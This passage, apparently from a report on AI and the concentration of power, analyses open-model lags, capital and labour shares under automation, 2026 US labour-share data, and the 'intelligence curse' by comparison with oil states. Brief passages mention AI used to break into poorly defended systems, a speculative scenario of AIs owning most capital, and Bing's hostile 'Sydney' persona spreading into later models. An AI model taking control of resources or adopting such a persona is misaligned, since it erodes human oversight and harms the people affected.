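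They also deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They accept that those markets look much more concentrated than the market for models, and don't predict whether this will change. If models become cheap and interchangeable while chips stay scarce, profits and bargaining power could move to chip owners. Competition among developers would then have spread much less power than it seemed to.

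### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models provide the best test of whether followers can keep up, because anyone can examine them. Recent measurements agree fairly well:

| What the measurement compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, in December 2026 | 93 days |
| Ergo, from Amazon, in December 2026 | 177 days |
| Length of the tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
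| Cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.3, from China | 6–7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measured how long open models took to reach closed models' earlier scores. The third is from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the fourth is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to the four months that Epoch AI found for general capability.

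Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months is therefore about right, and perhaps slightly pessimistic. The followers' models have also become useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it caused a sensation in January 2025. By August 2026, they judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March.

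A cheaper but less reliable model is a bargain only if its extra failures cost less to fix than it saves. Suppose an open model completes 65% of a set of programming tasks at $1 a task, while a closed model completes 85% at $10 a task. Over 100 tasks, the open model saves $900 but fails 20 more times, so it is cheaper overall only if finding and repairing each failure costs less than $45. That could easily be true of a small script, where failures are obvious, but is unlikely to be true of a bank's payment system.

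The two models can therefore coexist. Cheap open models take the work where mistakes are easy to find and correct, and frontier developers keep the work where mistakes are expensive. Competition from open models limits what a frontier developer can charge for routine tasks, as Goldstein and Salib predict.

It is less clear whether companies will keep releasing free models. A company that gives away its weights usually makes its money from something else. Korinek and Vipra say Meta released its early open models because it earned its revenue from advertising and was too far behind to sell a model anyway. Amazon has an even better reason to give models away, because it rents out chips. If Ergo makes AI cheaper and more popular, many of the people who use it will run it in Amazon's data centres. But a company that catches up with the frontier may prefer to start charging, and a government may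 decide that open models are too dangerous. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

### What a few months are worth

Most customers lose nothing by using a model that is six months behind the leader's. A firm that wants to summarise contracts doesn't need the best model once a cheap one does the job well enough. The leader can charge a high price only for work that no other company's model can do yet, and six months later its competitors' models can do that work too.

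In a conflict, an adequate model doesn't help against a better one. If one model can find software weaknesses six months before any other, its owner can use it to break into systems whose defenders have no comparable tool. The longest lag in the table is in cybersecurity, which weakens the hope that open models will balance power.

How much a lag matters also depends on the pace of progress. In Mozilla's data, the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so with a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can. If AI research accelerated until the length doubled every month, the same lag would make that ratio about 21. At present open models are improving faster than closed ones on this measure, doubling every 3.9 months, but their developers are following work that others have already done.

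An acceleration could also lengthen the lag if the leader's own AI speeds up its research. Korinek and Vipra warn that this "intelligence feedback loop" could let one developer dominate the market, which Goldstein and Salib don't consider. The fast followers in Goldstein and Salib's argument need to know what the leader has done, and a leader can keep its methods secret. Published measurements compare open models only with publicly available closed models, so if developers are holding back better ones, the real lag is already longer than the table suggests.

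Even a company that had fully caught up with the leading AI developers would need compute to run its model. At the end of 2025, Google owned nearly five times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined. If they had all run the same model, Google could have run nearly five times as many copies as the Chinese companies together.

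## If AI replaces labour, who receives the income?

The owners of chips and models earn a large income only if customers pay a lot for the work AI does. Today, most payment for work goes to people. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. In rich countries, capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of national income, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI could push capital's share far above that range if it replaces workers instead of giving them better tools.

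### Machines as tools or replacements

Economists often describe production with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution (how easily one input can replace another) is constant:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight of capital and σ is the elasticity. (When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1−a).) In competitive markets each input earns what its last unit adds to output. If k is capital per worker, capital's share of income is then:

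ak^ρ / (ak^ρ + 1 − a)

Suppose a is 0.4 and capital per worker rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and k^ρ is 10, so capital's share rises from 40% to 4/4.6, or about 87%. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and k^ρ is 0.01, so capital's share falls to 0.004/0.604, which is below 1%.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital's share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
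| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, there are soon too few people to operate extra machines. Trammell and Patel compare the machines' owners to a few families who own all the wells in a desert. Each family gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the price of water eventually falls so far that together they earn less than before. When the elasticity is above one, new machines stay useful however many there are.

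Wages rise in every row of the table, so a lower labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. In the top row, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 13%, but their pay rises to 4.6 times its original level, and capital income rises to 46 times its original level.

### Who owns the capital?

The formula divides income between labour and capital, but most owners of capital also work, and some workers own shares. Suppose a tenth of the population owns 90% of the capital and everyone earns the same wage. At the start, that tenth receives 90% of capital's 40% and a tenth of labour's 60%, or 42% of all income. When capital's share reaches 87%, the tenth receives about 80%. Its average member's income rises from 6.5 times that of an average person outside it to 35 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, the tenth would end up with about 11% of all income.

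A rising capital share can matter more than a rising concentration of ownership. If the top tenth bought all the remaining capital while capital's share of income stayed at 40%, the group's share of income would rise only from 42% to 46%. If it owned just half of the capital, it would receive about 45% of income even with capital's share at 87%. The large increase comes from a high capital share combined with ownership that is already very unequal.

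The assumption of 90% is realistic for company shares. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest tenth of American households owned 93% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half owned 1%. The poorest half had about 50% of their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect this property to gain little from automation because a cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy.

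### Machines that count as workers

In the formula, more capital always raises wages. That suits a machine that people work with, but an AI that does a person's whole job is more like an additional worker. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, therefore add machine labour M to human labour H:

Y = F(K, H + M)

K now represents only the ordinary capital that both human and machine workers use. Each extra machine worker competes with people for that capital, so wages fall and the capital's owners gain exactly what existing workers lose.

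Suppose the elasticity of substitution between ordinary capital and labour is one, capital receives 40% of income, and a machine workforce as large as the human one arrives overnight. Wages fall by 24% and the return on ordinary capital rises by 52%, which attracts investment. Once the stock of ordinary capital has doubled, wages return to their original level, but human workers receive 30% of income instead of 60% because machines now do half the work.

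This recovery is complete only if every input to production can be increased. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if land or another natural resource is in fixed supply, wages eventually fall and the owners of the scarce resource absorb the gains. For example, if land receives a tenth of income, and the stock of capital and the combined workforce both grow a thousandfold, wages halve while rents rise about 500-fold. Korinek and Stiglitz are still fairly optimistic, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, and a government could in principle use such a tax to compensate workers without discouraging production.

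They also distinguish these changes in wages and rents from the surplus that innovators earn. A company that owns an important invention can charge more than the invention cost to develop, as long as patents, secrecy or a lack of competitors protect it. When the protection ends, customers get the benefit through lower prices.

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an older paper by Hanson, estimates how fast the change could happen. In its model, while computers are expensive, they do only the jobs they are best at, and they make human workers more valuable. Once they are cheap enough to do any job, nobody will pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so wages would then fall at the same rate, and might drop below what a person needs to live on. The economy would grow by 45% a year instead of 4.3%, because the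 workforce could expand as fast as demand required. After ten years, output would be about 90 times as large and wages would be about 3% of what they had been.

Hanson assumed no taxes and machines that never wear out. As in his other forecasts, people could still grow rich if they kept their share of the capital.

The result for wages in his model reverses if even a small share of spending must go to human workers. Suppose only people can provide some services, perhaps because customers value being served by a human, and 5% of output keeps going to those people. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise almost as fast as output.

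### A limit on what human work can earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI could supply anything people spend money on. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of work people do, including physical work using machinery. He accepts that a human therapist has something a machine lacks, but argues that enough compute could make up for it. His example is a system that can imitate the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour.

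Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. As compute grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its wages are limited because employers would automate it once a worker cost more than the compute needed to replace her.

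A person's work is therefore worth at most the compute it saves, which limits the labour share:

labour share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the compute needed to reproduce everyone's work. As machine compute grows and the population doesn't, the limit on labour's share of income approaches zero.

Labour's share of income could take years to fall close to zero, even after AGI arrives. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, which together can perform roughly 2 × 10²² operations per second. If reproducing one person's work takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, reproducing the work of 8 billion people would take 8 × 10²⁵, or 4,000 times what those chips can perform. If machine compute kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would match the human total after about seven years. Four years later, labour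 could receive at most 1% of income. More efficient software would shorten this period, and a slower buildout of data centres would lengthen it.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so competitive employers outside the zone would have to pay them at least as much. He admits that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz found the same problem.

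Even if total wages rise, many individuals could lose income. If compute is the main constraint on automation, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If software is the main constraint, a new capability can put a whole occupation out of work almost at once, while people whose jobs machines can't yet do temporarily earn much higher wages.

### Saving and inheritance after full automation

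Trammell and Patel ask what would happen to the owners. They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered the return on it and raised wages. In support, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that if it did, factories could already in effect reproduce themselves and growth would have accelerated, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

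With full automation, this natural correction would disappear and capital's share would approach 100%. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same income to 1 if one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel estimate that it might settle at a level such as 0.95 if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. The highest coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

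If people save different fractions of their income, inequality keeps growing. Suppose two equally rich families live entirely on income from capital, and one saves 90% of it while the other saves 60%. At a return of 5% a year, the first family is a third richer after 20 years. At a return of 100%, which might be possible in an economy of self-reproducing factories, it is 31 times as rich. The second family's descendants could not catch up by working hard, because work would no longer pay much.

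The rich may also have better investments to choose from. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and most people can't buy shares in a private company while it is growing fastest. Poor countries would also be at a disadvantage. They have been catching up by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive, which would help little once AI had replaced those workers.

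Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Owners could avoid a national tax by building their next factory abroad, which would be easier once factories no longer needed skilled workers nearby.

The models differ in what they assume:

| Analysis | Scarce inputs | Saving and investment | Taxes |
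|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Human labour, until machines can replace it | Investors demand a constant return | None |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Land and other resources in fixed supply | Capital grows in response to higher returns | Could compensate workers if they fall on fixed resources or windfall gains |
| Restrepo | Only compute and human skill | Compute grows without limit, for reasons outside the model | None in the model |
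| Trammell and Patel | Natural resources, but with only about 5% of income for a long time | The rich save more and earn higher returns | Inequality keeps growing without a progressive tax on capital |

The disagreement about natural resources affects how much a land tax can raise. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right that land will absorb the gains, the tax can raise very large sums, but if resources keep receiving only 5% of income, it can't raise more than that.

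### Objections to the essay

Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on property rights lasting for generations while everything else changes. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds that combination implausible, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. One reader who commented on the essay thought AIs would end up owning most of the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people. Either possibility would hurt today's rich as well, so neither is much comfort to workers. Thompson also points to farming, which used to employ most people, as evidence that displaced workers find valuable new things to do. But full automation would, by definition, let AI do the new jobs too, which farm machinery could not.

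Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates several of them, including how fast equipment wears out. The rate of wear could change labour's share considerably, since Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year. If capital receives 87 of every 100 units of income but owners spend 40 of those replacing old machines, they keep 47 and workers receive 13. Labour's share of what is left is then 22% rather than 13%, which is still far below 60%.

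### Bottlenecks, competition and thin margins

A more serious objection is that full automation may never arrive. Suppose an operation requires reading a scan, which AI can do, and ten hours of nursing, which only people can do. If AI reads the scan for almost nothing, nearly the whole cost of the operation is nurses' pay. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could rise in an economy full of such bottlenecks.

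Korinek and Stiglitz describe another force that could protect workers. As wages become a smaller part of costs, inventors gain less by replacing workers and more by saving on other inputs, such as land or energy. Trammell and Patel doubt that this protection could be permanent, because if human work remained a bottleneck in a growing economy, wages would keep rising, and so would the reward for inventing a machine that could replace workers.

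Competition could also pass the gains to consumers. If wages halve but prices fall by 80%, a worker can buy two and a half times as much. But not all prices would fall equally. Consider a worker who earns $100 a day and spends $40 on rent and $60 on other things. If her wage halved and the other things became 80% cheaper, but her rent stayed the same, she would earn $50 and need $52 ($40 for rent and $12 for the rest). Korinek and Stiglitz expect competition for land to push rents up, and they point out that lower prices mainly benefit people who already have money to spend.

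AI companies may keep little of the income. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined economy of 2045, four AI companies together earn $400 billion in profit, only 0.06% of world output. Railways offer some precedent. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who traded the goods that trains carried, and very little to the railways' owners. However, thin margins at AI companies would not restore the labour share. The money customers pay for AI would go to the owners of chips, power stations and land, and whatever customers saved would go partly to the owners of other businesses. Margins could also stay high. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a case in which potential competitors stay out of the market because they expect the first company to cut its prices as soon as they enter.

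### The American figures for 2026

Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The rest includes profit, the earnings of self-employed people, taxes on production and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

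A second measure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), covers only businesses outside farming and puts the labour share of their output at 52.7% in the same quarter, the lowest since 1947. But the share had been falling for a long time. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9% in early 2000, when no AI could do general office work. GDN Online names weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes of the decline.

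Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. A gap like this lowers the labour share, but AI may not be the cause, because employers can also gain at workers' expense when jobs are scarce. Large-scale automation should make productivity grow unusually fast, yet it has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth in the latest quarter was much stronger, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but quarterly figures vary widely. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

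Employment figures are more suggestive. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. This pattern is consistent with AI being much better at office work than at physical work. But the 1.5 million estimate assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate.

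The AI boom could also lower the labour share before AI replaces many workers. A company that sells scarce chips at a high price earns large profits with few employees, even if its customers have not yet automated anything. Capital's share then rises because of the shortage, and it could fall again once chips become plentiful.

None of these figures measures concentration among owners. The labour share would be the same whether every American owned an equal stake in the AI companies or one family owned them all. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would widen ownership a little by letting small investors buy shares, but only people with savings could do so.

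## Would governments still answer to people whose work they no longer need?

If income moves from workers to the owners of machines, governments will have to raise more of their revenue from those owners. They could tax AI companies and spend the money on schools, hospitals and pensions, and most people might live better than before. Whether governments would do this depends partly on why they serve their citizens now. Drexler argued in 1986 that some states have kept their people alive only because they needed their labour. Political scientists have a milder version of this idea, in which rulers share money and power with people who could otherwise overthrow them or deprive them of income. They have tested it by studying countries that depend on oil revenue.

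A government can provide for people without answering to them. A sultan may build excellent hospitals for subjects who cannot remove him. AI could make such governments more common.

### What rulers need from people

Governments need people to pay taxes, run the economy and fight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), following the sociologist Charles Tilly, that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their people. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

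Military technology can change how many people a ruler needs. Drago and Laine take an ancient example from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. Advanced chips are more like bronze, because few companies can make them.

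In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) built a general theory of this dependence. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a military dictatorship this may be a few dozen generals, while in a democracy it is roughly as many voters as it takes to win an election. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods that only its members receive, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean air.

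Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. Divided among a coalition of 1,000 supporters, it would give each person $1 million, but among 10 million it would give each only $100. If the same money could pay for a health service worth $300 to every inhabitant, supporters would prefer the health service to cash once the coalition exceeded about 3.3 million people. In this theory, democratic leaders provide better public services because they need the support of too many people to win them over with cash.

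AI could reduce the number of people whose support a leader has to buy, by replacing soldiers and officials. It could also give the leader an income that doesn't depend on whether the population is healthy or educated. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write a government's revenue as:

R + N × t × f(g)

Governments get revenue from taxes on what people produce and from sources that need little work from citizens, such as oil or foreign aid. People produce more when the government supplies more public goods, such as schools and roads. Suppose that neglecting these halves what each taxpayer produces, while the number of taxpayers and the tax rate stay the same. A government that gets 10% of its revenue from oil and the rest from taxes then loses 45% of its revenue, but one that gets 90% from oil loses only 5%.

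Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help people organise against the government. A leader who fears a revolt can therefore try to appease people with more of these goods or make revolt harder by taking them away. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect leaders with plenty of unearned income and few essential supporters to take these goods away.

### Why would a ruler give away votes?

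The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich gave poor people the vote to prevent revolution, even though the poor could then tax them. The rich could have offered money instead, but the poor would not have trusted them to keep paying once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise of redistribution credible because it let the poor set future taxes themselves.

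Suppose a revolution would be worth $600 a year to each poor family after subtracting the damage it does, and the highest workable tax would give each family $1,000 a year. If the poor can threaten revolt in only one year out of five, they expect the rich to pay only in those years. That averages $200 a year, so they revolt unless they get the vote, which would let them expect $1,000 every year. If they could threaten revolt in four years out of five, they could expect an average of $800 a year without the vote, and the rich could keep power.

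A well-organised working class may therefore have to wait longer for democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919.

Their most detailed evidence comes from Britain. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Under the resulting law, only 813,000 people could vote and about 23 million still could not. The next reform followed the Hyde Park riots of 1866 and enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

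Historians have other explanations for the reforms, including changing values and competition between parties. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Enlightenment ideas had circulated for decades before most of the reforms, and that the Conservatives who passed the 1867 reform lost the next election. They accept that changing values mostly explain why British women gained the vote, and suggest that this was possible because women's suffrage did not greatly affect redistribution from rich to poor. People who pose no threat of revolution can apparently gain power through changing values, at least when the powerful lose little as a result.

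If AI made revolt hopeless, an elite in this model would never need to extend the vote. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that people who have the vote can't lose it, because they say it is hard to exclude people once political parties have formed. Their model therefore explains how people with leverage gained the vote, but not whether they could keep the vote if they later lost that leverage.

### The intelligence curse

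In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare AI with coal and oil rather than with the plough, the steam engine or the computer, which made people more productive. Like oil, advanced AI takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and its owners can earn money from it without relying on most people.

Some argue that once AI companies rather than workers provide the tax revenue, educating people or keeping them healthy no longer pays for itself. A government that spends on its people anyway risks falling behind rivals that spend the money on AI. People without earnings have little to bargain with and depend on the goodwill of governments and companies.

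Drago and Laine expect this to affect even jobs that people would rather leave to humans. Parents may always want human teachers, but that doesn't give the government a reason to pay for schools.

Drago and Laine would also take it as a sign of the curse if AI companies came to provide a share of government revenue similar to what oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Norway and Saudi Arabia treat their citizens very differently, so the source of a government's money can't be the only thing that affects how it treats them.

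The argument's weakest assumption is that spending on people has to pay for itself. Governments already spend heavily on people who will never repay the money, such as the dying. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions have "lots of inertia", but argue that material incentives win in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, whereas industrial ones needed educated workers and a fair amount of freedom. These changes took generations or longer, so the history is compatible with a generous government staying generous for the lifetime of everyone now alive.

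### How economy, culture and state could drift

The intelligence curse benefits the owners of AI or the rulers who tax them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could eventually leave even those people without control. They distinguish two ways people influence large institutions. One is deliberate, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is a side effect of taking part, because an institution that runs on human work has to keep its workers alive and reasonably cooperative. They think people underestimate the second kind because nobody has seen a society without it.

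Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, more and more production would serve companies and their machines. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI companies and machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

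Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and respond to much of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

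Three changes could together weaken citizens' influence over the state. The state would rely less on their taxes. AI could do more of the work of police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders. AI could also draft and interpret laws until few people understood them. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but the winners would depend on AI systems to understand the law and work out how to change it. Voting out a minister could therefore change little.

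Kulveit and colleagues also describe a problem with taxing AI to support everyone. The payments would make up for lost wages, but a government funded by AI instead of its citizens' taxes would need their cooperation less, while they would depend on it for income. People who had lost economic power would then rely more on political institutions just as those institutions were weakening.

Kulveit and colleagues argue less convincingly that the three kinds of drift reinforce one another. They show that influence between economy, culture and state can do harm, for example when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. But governments in many countries eventually restricted smoking, and attitudes changed. The same links can correct a problem or make it worse, and they don't estimate which is more likely.

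### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this question, because a rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource and little on taxing its people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP, and used regression analysis to separate the effect of oil from other influences, such as Islam. Countries that relied more on oil tended to have more authoritarian governments, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops did not. Ross had pointed out that farming employs far more people and that its income usually goes to private producers.

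He tested three explanations:

- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less say.
- They can spend more on police and soldiers.
- Growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that usually help democracy.

All three could apply to AI. The idea that taxes lead people to demand representation is the most disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

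Comparisons between countries have a weakness, because Kuwait might have been a monarchy without oil too. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data reaching back to the nineteenth century. If oil causes dictatorship, a country that comes to rely more on oil should become less democratic, or at least fall behind similar countries in democracy. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources was associated with slightly more democracy.

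Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil should have changed over such a long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled the oil industry in many countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and allowed the effect to change at that point, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely, but only since the 1970s.

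This reply supports a narrower version of the resource curse, in which oil helps dictators stay in power if the profits reach them. That doesn't show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found a similar divide in a study of 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They treated a five-year rise in demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions as a sign of a growing threat to the leader. They then tracked an index of how easily people could organise over the next five years, based on civil liberties, the number of radios, general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. Extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP lowered the index by about a fifth of a standard deviation when a threatened leader depended on very few supporters, but made no significant difference when the leader depended on many.

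The study has weaknesses. It counts general strikes both as a threat to the leader and as a sign of freedom. Oil also had at least as strong an effect in small-coalition countries where unrest was declining, so fear of revolution can't be the whole explanation. But the most important result for AI is the contrast between small and large coalitions, which suggests that unearned income is much more dangerous where rulers already need few people.

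### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Even dictators use oil money very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since then. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The real gap is probably even larger, because child mortality normally covers the first five years of life and infant mortality only the first.

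Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos came to power in Oman during a left-wing rebellion and had good reason to win people over, while President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea could leave the money to a small circle around him. This fits the theory that rulers pay people who could endanger them. Oman therefore offers little reassurance about AI. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt far less threatening, and they point out that a ruler who has bought people off can always return to repression. Even after they got hospitals, Omanis still had no power to remove the sultan.

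Norway is a better model. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant, and is one of the world's richest and most democratic countries. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden explains that it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and critical media when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Botswana shows that a country needn't be rich to stay democratic while depending on natural resources. It relied on non-fuel minerals more than any other country in Ross's table, and it has held competitive elections since independence.

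However, Norway still depends on its citizens' work. Oil pays for less than a third of government spending, fuel exports in the mid-1990s were 13% of GDP compared with 38% in Oman, and a strike could bring the country to a halt. Norway's success shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly while it still needs its people.

### How AI differs from oil

Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries because its oil will run out or the world will stop buying it, and it needs skilled people to build them. The owners of AI don't face a similar deadline for finding another source of income.

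Oil also replaces only the money that rulers need from people. Even the richest oil monarch still depends on soldiers, police and clerks. AI might replace these workers too, which would remove a safeguard that exists in every oil state and could help a small group seize power.

The two remaining differences are more reassuring. In the classic definition of a rentier state, the money comes from foreigners and goes straight to the government. Much of the income from AI comes from customers at home, and it goes first to private companies. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to hinder democracy only when governments took over the profits, a privately owned AI industry might not make governments less dependent on their citizens in the same way. Governments could become dependent on the companies instead. A government that nationalised its AI industry would be much more like an oil state.

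Taxing private AI companies may also raise less than Drago and Laine expect, because competition could keep profits low. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme possibility. A rich family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and ran its household, there would be few transactions left to tax. The government would then no longer need its people's work, but it would also be too poor to copy Oman even if it wanted to.

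Most leading AI developers are in the United States, where leaders need tens of millions of votes. The evidence from oil suggests that countries whose leaders depend on so many voters can receive unearned income without losing their freedoms. China, the other major developer of AI, lacks this protection.

### Are votes enough?

The simplest objection to the intelligence curse is that people don't need a job to vote, and the theory of winning coalitions supports this objection. In a democracy, the winning coalition depends on the electoral rules, and a voter who produces nothing counts as much as an engineer. A party that proposed to abandon the unemployed would lose votes to one that promised to support them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add that members of a large coalition generally gain as it grows, so they have good reason to oppose anyone who tries to shrink it.

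Pensioners are the best real example of people whose work governments no longer need. Higher Social Security benefits can account for the entire fall in poverty among older Americans between 1967 and 2000, from 30% to 13%, according to research that Carvalho cites. He believes the welfare state is unaffordable in its present form but that politicians can't dismantle it. If governments served only people who brought in revenue, pensions would have been among the first programs they cut.

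Defenders of the intelligence curse argument can reply that pensioners have allies who still work. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they vote for pensions too. Pensioners can also say they have paid for their benefits, which a 25-year-old who has never found a job cannot say. Unemployed people of working age can vote too, but they usually have much less political support.

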